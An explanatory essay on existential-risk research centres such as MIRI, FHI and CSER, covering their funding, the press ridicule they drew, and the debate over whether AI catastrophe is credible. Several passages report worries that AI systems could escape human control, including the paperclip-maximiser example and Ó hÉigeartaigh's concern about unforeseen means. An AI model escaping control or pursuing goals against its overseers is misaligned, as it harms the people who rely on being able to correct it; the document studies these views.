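# Existential-Risk Research Centres and the Credibility of Technological Catastrophe

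## What are existential-risk research centres?

Existential-risk research centres are organisations that study how humanity might go extinct, or collapse and never recover, and how to prevent this. The best-known ones have all appeared since 2000. They concentrate on dangers from technology, such as engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and, above all, artificial intelligence (AI). None of these has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale, which is why some people have mocked the centres, while others have funded them.

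The five existential-risk research centres that come up repeatedly are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and two American non-profits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

### What counts as an existential risk

Most of the field still uses the definition of existential risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly each of those people would fare. A stolen car is a loss that one person can get over, a genocide destroys a people, and a thinning ozone layer affects everyone but humanity can cope with it. He called a risk "existential" only if it was both global and terminal, meaning that it would "annihilate Earth-originating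 intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The definition depends mainly on permanence. It excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could recover from either. A disaster can qualify without killing anyone. A world government that froze society for ever would count, as would a permanent halt to technological progress. Bostrom measured humanity's "potential" against a future of radically enhanced, "posthuman" beings, an ambition that many people who want to avoid extinction do not share.

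Global catastrophic risk is a wider and looser category that includes any serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, so it was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom judged that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential either. Two decades later Xia and colleagues, who model how smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, estimated that such a war could kill more than two billion people. Other modellers expect less smoke and milder effects. Even if the higher estimate is right, the war might still not be existential in Bostrom's sense, so calling a risk "not existential" offers very little reassurance.

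### The centres and their money

Scientists worried about man-made extinction long before anyone founded an institute to study it. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and later added its Doomsday Clock. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed a manifesto warning that nuclear war might end the human race. These efforts dealt mainly with nuclear weapons, which already existed. Around 2000 a few writers began to study extinction as a general subject, including risks from future technologies. Bostrom complained in 2002 that there was more scholarship on the dung fly than on existential risk, and the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* the following year.

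MIRI is the oldest of the five. By its own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem, now called alignment. It took its present name in 2013 and worked for some years on the mathematics of the problem. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the research would succeed in time. They now campaign for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in a 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

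Donations fund MIRI. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry reports that MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. Open Philanthropy is a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year. Its first fundraiser in six years aimed for $6 million but raised just over $1.8 million and secured a matching grant of $1.6 million.

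Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history written after the institute closed, Anders Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, recalls that the first money came from James Martin through the Oxford school that now bears his name. For the first few years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Up to 2016, the Martin School supplied 60 per cent of the funding, the reinsurer Amlin 20 per cent and private donors the rest. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff grew to about 40.

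FHI researchers wrote philosophy papers on how to reason about disasters that have never happened, technical papers on AI safety, and policy reports for governments. They also wrote two widely read books, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

CSER began with a chance meeting between Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn told Price that in pessimistic moments he rated an accident with AI as a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price introduced Tallinn to Rees, and in November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced their plan for a centre. Press coverage soon referred to the *Terminator* films.

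CSER's founders started with a broader list of risks than MIRI's, covering biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI. The centre aims to reduce the risk of human extinction or civilisational collapse, according to its *About us* page. It does much of its work by bringing specialists together. In one exercise, 30 European and American experts picked out 20 emerging issues in biological engineering, and CSER researchers presented the results to the states that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. A $1 million grant, described on the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* page, helped pay for a five-year director's post from 2023.

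FLI, which made that grant, funds research and convenes meetings more than it does research of its own. Tallinn founded it in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. Its first round of grants, in 2015, included $1.8 million for FHI researchers. Its conferences in Puerto Rico (2015) and at Asilomar in California (2017) brought together people worried about AI and people building it.

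Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS, the youngest of the centres, in San Francisco in 2022. It does technical research on AI safety, runs a computing cluster for researchers in the field and has offered fellowships to philosophers. The public knows it mostly for a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI professors and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

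The centres are closely connected through their funders, founders and staff. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI and FHI, and FLI funded FHI and CSER. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director. Tallinn co-founded two of the five centres and invested early in Anthropic, and ties like this lead critics to ask who gains from the alarm. So when several centres agree that a danger is serious, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate staff and donors.

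### Why they concentrate on technology

Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no comparable record of surviving new technologies.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, quantified the first half of that argument. If the annual chance of natural extinction, μ, is small and constant, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The odds of surviving that long would have been about one in a million if μ were 1 in 14,000, and about one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000. They concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly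 1 in 8,700 per century.

The method has the advantage of covering natural dangers that nobody has thought of yet. But only survivors can do the calculation, so perhaps humanity was merely lucky. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues tested this objection with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. In the simplest model, luck could shift their ceilings by no more than a factor of two. If extinction struck often, the few species that survived long enough to ask the question would mostly be ones that had developed quickly, so they would look back on a short history, whereas humans look back on a long one. The argument fails only if the path to science must take close to 200,000 years, with almost no chance of a quicker route, which the researchers found implausible.

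Direct observation also suggests that the risk from some hazards is low. Astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and the chance that one hits the Earth in the coming century is around 1 in 120,000.

The same calculation gives little reassurance about nuclear weapons. Humanity has lived with them for 81 years, which by the one-in-ten standard rules out only annual risks above about 1 in 35. There is no comparable record for an engineered pandemic or a superintelligence, but the lack of an upper limit on a risk is not evidence that the risk is high. The survival record justifies calm about volcanoes and asteroids, while the risk from technology could still be anywhere from negligible to alarming. Anyone who claims it is alarming needs other arguments.

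### Three meanings of "credible"

People who call a technological catastrophe credible may mean that it is likely, that it is plausible enough to deserve study, or that studying it can produce knowledge. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject another.

MIRI makes the strongest claim about likelihood, that everyone will die if companies build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Bostrom's version in 2002 was milder. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and called this a subjective opinion. He also made the claim about study, writing that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the chance were about 1 per cent, because so much is at stake. Price made the same modest case for study when Cambridge announced CSER, saying that nobody could predict a disaster from AI with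 certainty and that this uncertainty was the reason to find out more.

Whether anyone can learn more about a risk is a separate matter from how serious it is. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute counted showing that rigorous research on such questions was possible as a major contribution. A sceptic might grant that advanced AI could be dangerous and still doubt that philosophers in 2005 could learn anything useful about machines that did not yet exist. Even a very high estimate of the danger would not answer that objection, because it is about the research.

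Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's designers worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom calls it the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. The worry deserved study even though the catastrophe was never likely, and the study gave an answer. People who ridicule such worries usually argue that the catastrophe is unlikely and don't address the case for research. Advocates make the opposite mistake when they persuade people that a 1 per cent risk merits a research budget and then talk as though they had shown that catastrophe is probable.

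### Two ways to be wrong

A smoke alarm can go off over burnt toast, which is a false positive, or stay silent during a fire, which is a false negative. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer fires but gives more false alarms. Most households accept this trade because a false positive wastes a minute, while a false negative may kill someone. But repeated false alarms can also lead someone to take the battery out, which leaves the household with no warning of a real fire.

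The case for the risk centres relies on this imbalance. People learned to manage car crashes, floods and epidemics by trial and error, but Bostrom argues that an existential disaster allows no second trial, so a false negative could not be corrected.

The harm from a false positive depends on how people respond to the alarm. Paying a few dozen researchers to study an imaginary danger wastes a few million dollars a year and their time, while stopping a technology forfeits every benefit it would have brought. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that, in an extreme case, states might have a duty to attack a country that refused to regulate a sufficiently dangerous technology. A false positive could then lead to an unnecessary war.

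## How were the centres received, and how did their founders reply?

The case for studying unlikely disasters reached a mass audience in November 2012, when the University of Cambridge announced the plan for CSER. MIRI, then twelve years old, and FHI, then seven, had rarely drawn such wide attention. Much of the attention CSER received was mockery, which its founders spent the next several years answering.

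### The launch at Cambridge

The University of Cambridge's announcement named biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change alongside AI, but the rest was almost entirely about AI. It opened with I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician and wartime codebreaker, who predicted in 1965 that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would be humanity's last invention, and it mentioned that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Price compared humanity's possible future with that of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their habitat, not because people hate them. The announcement gave no example of a biological or climatic disaster, and it did not use the word "robot".

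Press coverage still led with robots. The BBC illustrated *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* with a picture from *The Terminator* and reported that the Cambridge scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), an Associated Press report, quoted Price making the narrower point that dismissal was dangerous because nobody knew how serious the risks were or how soon they might arrive. He was worried about machines that are "not malicious" but have no regard for human interests, whereas an uprising would require machines that want to overthrow someone. The BBC did include his remark about malice further down. It also listed the centre's subjects as biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change, leaving out AI, the focus of its headline and picture.

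Other outlets copied these stories and changed them further. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012), which drew on the BBC, reported that the centre planned, "believe it or not", to study a robot takeover "Terminator style". Another version announced a centre for "terminator studies" that would examine the "four greatest threats" to humanity. Its list put AI first and replaced nanotechnology with nuclear war. Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) credited the *Daily Mail*. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* and Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI* had the same list. A Slashdot reader objected that AI was the least likely of the four to kill everyone, "seeing as it doesn't exist". In The Hooded Utilitarian's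 *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an English professor who studies superheroes congratulated the founders on being willing to look even sillier.

The only count of the coverage is a small, informal one from LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded. In the thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a commenter went through 16 stories linked in the opening post. Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films and 11 mentioned them in the text. Only the *New Scientist* story did not refer to the *Terminator*, Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the computer in *2001*. One forum member had picked the stories, and Google News was listing 119 sources at the time, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

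The founders were partly responsible for this. In the same thread, a commenter called Sean, who gave his job as project manager at FHI and was almost certainly Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, described the launch as a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash". He added that CSER had no employees yet and was still raising seed money. Reporters therefore had no findings to write about, only an idea and some famous names. The university had put AI, the most cinematic part of the idea, first, and the press added the talk of an uprising.

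A writer on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, tried to explain why so many reporters referred to the same film. The writer suggested that editors like the contrast between staid old Cambridge and the wild threats it is contemplating. They illustrate it with an image readers already know, even if the researchers have explained that the real danger is different. Reporters then copy one another, distort the story a little more each time, and form their own impression of the subject from the distorted coverage.

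The same writer coined the term "silliness heuristic" for the snap judgement that a claim is not worth considering. People may find a claim silly because it sounds absurd, because it would make no practical difference to them, because low-status people believe it, or because their community would not tolerate it. Of these reasons, only absurdity is relevant to whether the claim is true. The judgement also spreads by association, so CSER's link with robots may have made its interest in viruses and climate look silly too, though nobody seems to have measured this.

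### How the founders answered

Price told Hui that people tended to regard the subject as "a flakey concern", but maintained that uncertainty about such high stakes was a reason to investigate. In the university's announcement, he added that if some of the risks were real, leaving them outside "serious" investigation for merely sociological reasons would be a further danger.

This reply is incomplete, because nobody can be certain about most imaginable disasters. High stakes justify investigating one only if there is some reason to think it could happen. The writer on Practical Ethics gave the example of demon-summoning. Most people would want astronomers to investigate an asteroid if experts disagreed about the chance of an impact, but few would pay anyone to find out whether demonologists might destroy the world, although the stakes would be just as high.

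Price (2013) gave his reason two months after the launch, in the *New York Times* article *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. He argued that nothing known about the brain prevents machines from one day outdoing it. But he claimed no great expertise, said he had not yet seen a strong argument for Tallinn's level of pessimism, and reported that a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria found the AI risk comparatively far-fetched. Some years later, in interviews that the Templeton World Charity Foundation published, he put the chance of an existential disaster this century from AI, or from synthetic biology, between zero and 10 per cent. He called this a rough guess, based mostly on talking to people who knew more than he did.

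Around the time of the launch, io9, a science and science-fiction website, joked that Rees had become a modern Chicken Little, and reported that his *Our Final Century* gave humanity an even chance of surviving until the next century. Rees said his odds had stayed about the same, but he described the danger as an event that would "significantly set back civilization", which humanity could survive. He also complained that academics mostly ignored or dismissed such risks.

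His main reply was that people worry about the wrong things. In a *Guardian* article with the *Terminator* in its header, he wrote that people are in denial about unlikely events with enormous consequences, and gave the recent financial crash as an example. The Mancunion's *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'* quoted the article. He took up the theme again in *Science* in March 2013. CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013) reproduces the opening of that piece, which contrasts the air crashes and food carcinogens that people in rich countries worry about with disasters that have not happened yet but would devastate the world if they happened even once.

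Rees is probably right that people fear some small hazards too much, but it doesn't follow that they fear nanotechnology too little. The financial crash is also an awkward example. Few people saw it coming, but economists had a long record of earlier bank failures and other crises to study, and there is no such record for runaway nanomachines.

*We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks*, a longer essay by Rees (2013), responds to the charge that warnings like his are an "exaggerated Jeremiad", given that human societies have survived storms, earthquakes and pestilence for millennia. Rees replied, as Bostrom had in 2002, that man-made threats are too new for that record to be reassuring. His best evidence was the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy at one stage put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Rees mentioned computers only near the end, where he asked whether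 to worry about "another SF scenario", a network that developed a mind of its own. He later told the Templeton World Charity Foundation's interviewer that he thought such a takeover rather remote, and that the misuse of biology and cyber-attacks worried him more in the short term. Rees, the most eminent scientist among the founders, was therefore much less worried than Tallinn about the danger that had made the headlines.

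Rees also had a maxim that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable. He used it in an interview for Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, and Rees (2021), in *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?*, credited it to Nate Silver, the American election forecaster. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, had already made the point in his 1962 foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, where he warned of a tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces the passage, and an *Author's Note* on the website of Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, cites page viii of the foreword.

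Schelling explained how planners come to confuse the strange with the improbable. A possibility they have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they judge it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously.

That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a danger merely because it sounds odd. But it doesn't help distinguish a real danger, such as Pearl Harbor, from an imaginary one, such as a demon, because most of the strange things that nobody has considered really are improbable. American planners in 1941 also had much more evidence than CSER did. Japan had a navy, aircraft carriers and a motive, and Schelling argued that the attack was hardly reckless once Japan had decided on war.

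According to Price's essay, Tallinn defended the work by comparing it to wearing a seat belt, which takes little effort and makes sense even if an accident is unlikely and the belt might not help. Price admitted that belts occasionally make things worse. He added that many people leave them off in taxis, perhaps out of optimism or a feeling that "caution isn't cool", and suspected that worrying about catastrophes has a similar image problem.

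The seat-belt comparison works as an argument for a modest research budget. But engineers know how often cars crash and have tested seat belts, while in 2013 nobody knew what equivalent protection against superintelligence would look like. CSER was asking for something closer to funding for the early research needed to find out.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation's interviewer that the ideas in the *Terminator* films were "entirely unrealistic". He argued that a film needs a protagonist and a story, and that people who think in film plots consider only a few of the ways in which things could go wrong. He feared that a capable system might pursue a harmless-sounding goal by means its designers had not foreseen. He thus rejected the killer robots but still concluded that machines might escape human control. A sceptic may find that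 conclusion no more likely without the robots, and the films' errors are not evidence either way.

The more careful version was also hard to get into print. In August 2014 the *Guardian* ran a feature about CSER with a headline about a scientific "A-Team" and a "paperclip apocalypse". A member of the centre, apparently Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote in the LessWrong thread *Article in the Guardian about CSER* that he had sent the newspaper some worst-case scenarios, with a note that each might have only a 1 per cent chance of occurring, and that the article left out many of his qualifiers. He had also mentioned the "paperclip maximiser", a toy example of a machine that pursues a trivial goal with catastrophic results, and was dismayed to see it presented as a literal fear.

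CSER considered accepting only press invitations that let its staff write or check the text. MIRI had already cut back on interviews, and FHI kept a list of journalists it trusted. Several people in a discussion thread thought one view of the press coverage was too gloomy. They found the article under discussion unusually serious, and one recalled two earlier articles that had been "about 30% Terminator references".

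### Cambridge as a counterweight

The choice of Cambridge was a reply to the ridicule. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls telling Rees in spring 2012 that some of their proposed subjects were "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unexamined because of their reputation. They decided the centre could act as a "reputational counterweight", using the standing of the university and their distinguished supporters to make neglected subjects more respectable. io9 listed Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers, the geneticist George Church and Tegmark among the early advisers.

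The plan rested on a theory about how science treats odd ideas, which CSER's founders set out in a grant application to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the work in 2015. They wrote that scientists are under strong pressure to work within accepted ideas, and that those who resist are often shunned for years. Most fringe proposals deserve rejection, they argued, and the good ones usually win in the end, but delay could be extremely harmful when the idea is a warning of catastrophe. Price calls the worst cases "reputation traps", subjects so disreputable that anyone who approaches them with an open mind loses standing too. In 2017 CSER held a workshop on how to protect useful mavericks from what its organisers called science's "immune system".

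Prestige of this kind gives people very little reason to believe a claim. A person's reputation is evidence for a claim if they earned it on similar questions and would have kept quiet had the claim looked false. Neither condition held in 2012. None of the three founders had made his name in AI research, and Price said repeatedly that he was no expert on it. They also lent Cambridge's name to these subjects because the subjects were neglected, before the centre had examined any of them, so they would have lent it whether or not the dangers were real.

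Even scientists' standing in the relevant field can mislead people about whether a claim is true. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. A physicist friend of Price's gave the claim extra credit because respectable scientists had made it. The result turned out to be an error caused by an optical cable that someone on the team had not tightened properly.

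Prestige is a much better reason to listen. Nobody can investigate every strange warning, and respected people risk some of their reputation if they back a foolish cause, so their support is a reasonable way to decide which warnings get an initial hearing. Price also wanted CSER to help determine which neglected risks needed attention and which "could safely be left on the sidelines". By that standard, CSER justifies its use of Cambridge's name as much when it finds that a risk can be set aside as when it confirms one.

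There is a little evidence that the borrowed name changed how people heard the argument. Bryan Appleyard, who interviewed both groups for the *Sunday Times* in 2012, found Yudkowsky simplistic about moral norms and credited the Cambridge group with a "much more sophisticated grasp" of the issues. He quoted Price's remark that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. MIRI's *Once again, a reporter thinks our positions are the opposite* (2012) complained that Yudkowsky had been making this point for years, and quoted a paper he wrote in 2005 that uses the same image.

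MIRI's staff had a grievance, and Appleyard denied making a mistake. But if a reporter can hear an idea from a Cambridge professor and take it as a correction of the people who had published it for years, the idea's reception depends heavily on who presents it. This suggests that the counterweight worked, and that a respectful hearing is a poor guide to whether an idea is true.

The centres went on to attract funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the Templeton grant central to CSER's success, because traditional funders did not readily support such work. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust for a new centre on the future of AI, which Price describes as a spin-off from CSER. Bostrom had told io9 that the Cambridge project might raise humanity's total effort to secure its long-term future by a fifth. That estimate mostly reflects how little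 effort was being made.

It is hard to say how much of this the strategy achieved. By 2015 AI was advancing quickly, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had all drawn attention to its dangers, so funders had other reasons to be interested. The prestige also made the centres easier to joke about, because editors enjoyed the contrast between an ancient university and a film about robots.

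### The open letter and the Luddite Award

The writer on Practical Ethics had considered several other ways to escape ridicule and found a drawback in each. Researchers could describe their work so dully that no reporter would cover it, but then officials and funders might not care about it either. They could speak only to important people, but important people are as prone to snap judgements as anyone else. They could play down their radical-sounding ideas, but they would soon be trying to silence colleagues who voiced them. Leading people slowly from one sensible step to the next seemed best, though it might take a lifetime.

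FLI's founders combined private talks with mild language. The guests at their Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 included researchers from Google and DeepMind and some policymakers. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose centre helped to organise it, told an interviewer for the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the organisers wanted these people to speak openly, away from journalists. The meeting led to an open letter, signed by thousands of people, that called for research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable.

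The people who built AI had now publicly backed research into its safety, which CSER's launch had not achieved. The letter won this support by being vague enough that even someone who thought extinction by AI absurd could honestly sign it. The signatures therefore show broad support for research, but almost nothing about how many signers feared a catastrophe.

Mild language did not prevent ridicule either. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the year's worst ideas for holding back technology. On 21 December ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking. The other nine nominees included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" and American states that limited automatic licence-plate readers. In January ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists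 had won with 27 per cent of a public vote.

The foundation complained about false positives. Its president, Robert Atkinson, argued that innovation brings higher living standards, better health and a cleaner environment, and that too many people stubbornly oppose it. ITIF acknowledged the irony that hardly anyone invested more in AI research than Musk, but objected that his talk of "summoning the demon" set the field back. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, reported that the foundation conceded neither Musk nor Hawking was really a Luddite and considered them guilty only of "feverish hand-wringing".

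Tegmark and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*, which FLI published. They asked the foundation to stop attacking scientists and engineers who made reasoned arguments about managing powerful technology, which they called "not Luddism, but common sense". A blogger was ruder in ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, saying the award had been "dumb" from the start because not all innovation is good.

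Russell's standing counted for more here than Rees's had at the CSER launch, because Russell had earned his in AI. The vote is weak evidence of opinion, since anyone could take part and nearly three-quarters of the voters preferred another candidate. The worry that alarm would hold AI back was at least testable, and the evidence has gone against it. Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2016. Alarm even brought in some of the money, because Musk had co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 partly out of fear of what AI might do.

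### The statement of 2023

CAIS also gathered signatures, but for a more specific statement. In a single sentence published on 30 May 2023, it wrote that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained in a short preamble that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that the statement was meant to make widely known how many experts shared them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them for work that underlies modern AI, did not.

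A list like this can make researchers more willing to say they worry about extinction. They may have kept quiet because they expected their colleagues to laugh, and those colleagues may have kept quiet for the same reason. Once the names are public, they can see that others worry too.

The signatures of AI researchers are also better evidence of danger than Cambridge's name was, because they know how the systems work. But the evidence is still fairly weak, partly because a petition does not record how many people refused to sign it. The sentence they signed also gives no probability, mechanism or date, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 90 per cent could both agree to it. And people who can build a system may not be able to forecast its effects. Price himself said in an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation that experts are notoriously bad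 at prediction.

Politicians quickly took notice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) reported in October that the question had been discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had raised it in the European Parliament. The backlash was also quick. About four weeks after the statement appeared, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. Some critics also suspected that the alarm served the industry, because company bosses had signed the statement.

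In 2012 Price had asked only that people not dismiss the subject. He now argued that anyone who did dismiss it carried the burden of proof. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", meant that the more damage a disaster would do, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. He borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room would rather admit a healthy patient than miss a heart attack, whereas a court would rather free the guilty than convict the innocent, so the burden of proof falls on different sides. Price argued that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be sure enough to dismiss the subject, and that the people they were dismissing, including Russell, were no longer on the fringe.

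This is a strong argument against flat dismissal, and Price used it to call for attention and for preparing institutions. It gives less support to a campaigner who wants a ban, because a ban is more like a conviction, and Douglas's comparison then supports a higher standard of proof.

### Saying it bluntly

Yudkowsky and Soares do want a ban, and they stopped trying to sound moderate. Soares explained why in *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger*, an essay from June 2025. In his experience, people respond to a speaker's manner as well as the words, so a speaker who sounds embarrassed about the danger leads listeners to find it embarrassing too. He advised people to say what they believe as though it were sensible, because he thinks it is. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out that September, and its title follows his advice.

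The book sold well despite its bluntness. The publisher also promoted it with endorsements, including those of Stephen Fry, the actor, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, neither of whom is an authority on AI. Eminent outsiders were still helping the argument get a hearing thirteen years after the Cambridge launch.

Reviewers of the book disagreed sharply. David Shariatmadari took its argument seriously in the *Guardian*. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared reading its digressions to being locked in a room with annoying students who were trying magic mushrooms. Jacob Aron, in *New Scientist*, found the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. *New Scientist* was the only outlet in the LessWrong count that had covered CSER without a film reference.

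Some of the most damaging criticism came from people who already worried about AI. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine linked to effective altruism, objected that the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on AI improving so suddenly that nobody can learn from earlier failures, and that they do too little to defend this assumption. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, made a similar complaint. Both could accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still reject the book's thesis that everyone will die, which is much harder to support.

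Price could maintain his 2012 position despite almost any doubt about AI, because he had claimed only that the question was open. The main drawback of the blunt approach is that Yudkowsky and Soares have to defend every step of a long argument. But readers know exactly what they believe and what they want governments to do, which nobody could have learned from the signatures on FLI's 2015 letter. Their book's sales figures do not measure how many readers it persuaded.

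## Is the idea of a technological catastrophe far-fetched?

Some of the people who laughed at the risk centres also had serious objections. They said that the danger came from science fiction, that such an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence, that machines cannot really think, that the technology was too distant to matter, and that the predicted catastrophe depended on too many doubtful steps. Nearly all of these critics were talking about AI. Engineered viruses attract much less mockery, probably because natural ones already kill people.

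The claim about AI has two parts. The capability premise is that people will build superintelligence. The catastrophe premise is that it would, or easily could, wipe out humanity or ruin its future for good. Many people now accept something close to the capability premise and still reject the catastrophe premise, so an argument for one does not establish the other.

### A plot from science fiction

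Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and at the Chinese company Baidu, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that warnings of extinction were science fiction. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was still saying so in September 2026.

The idea has a long history both in fiction and outside it. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and later worked the idea into a novel. In 1951, 33 years before the first *Terminator* film, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, warned the public to expect intelligent machines to "take control" eventually.

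An idea's appearance in fiction is hardly evidence for or against it. Nineteenth-century novelists wrote about travel to the Moon and travel through time, and only the first has since happened.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, makes a stronger version of the complaint in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He objects to the idea that AI companies will reach superintelligence by having their models write ever better versions of themselves. Futurists have repeated this idea since I. J. Good proposed it in the 1960s, and Newport thinks it lets people discuss sci-fi scenarios solemnly without dealing with the technical details. He is asking for a mechanism, and it is fair to ask that of anyone who predicts a disaster.

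### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, seemed to have a similar rule in mind when she told *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her remark in a philosophical study of objections common in the press.

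The rule follows from the arithmetic of probability. To update a belief, a person multiplies their starting odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false would raise that chance to about 1 in 100, a big change, but the person should still expect humanity to survive.

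The rule is therefore a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, but much less of one for Price, whose rough guess was between zero and 10 per cent.

The starting figure is also hard to choose. No species has ever invented its own replacement, which suggests a tiny number, but the number should be larger if the right comparison is with more capable species pushing out less capable ones, which has happened often and which people are now doing to gorillas. Nobody has shown which comparison is right, so a critic who starts at 1 in 10,000 has to defend that figure too.

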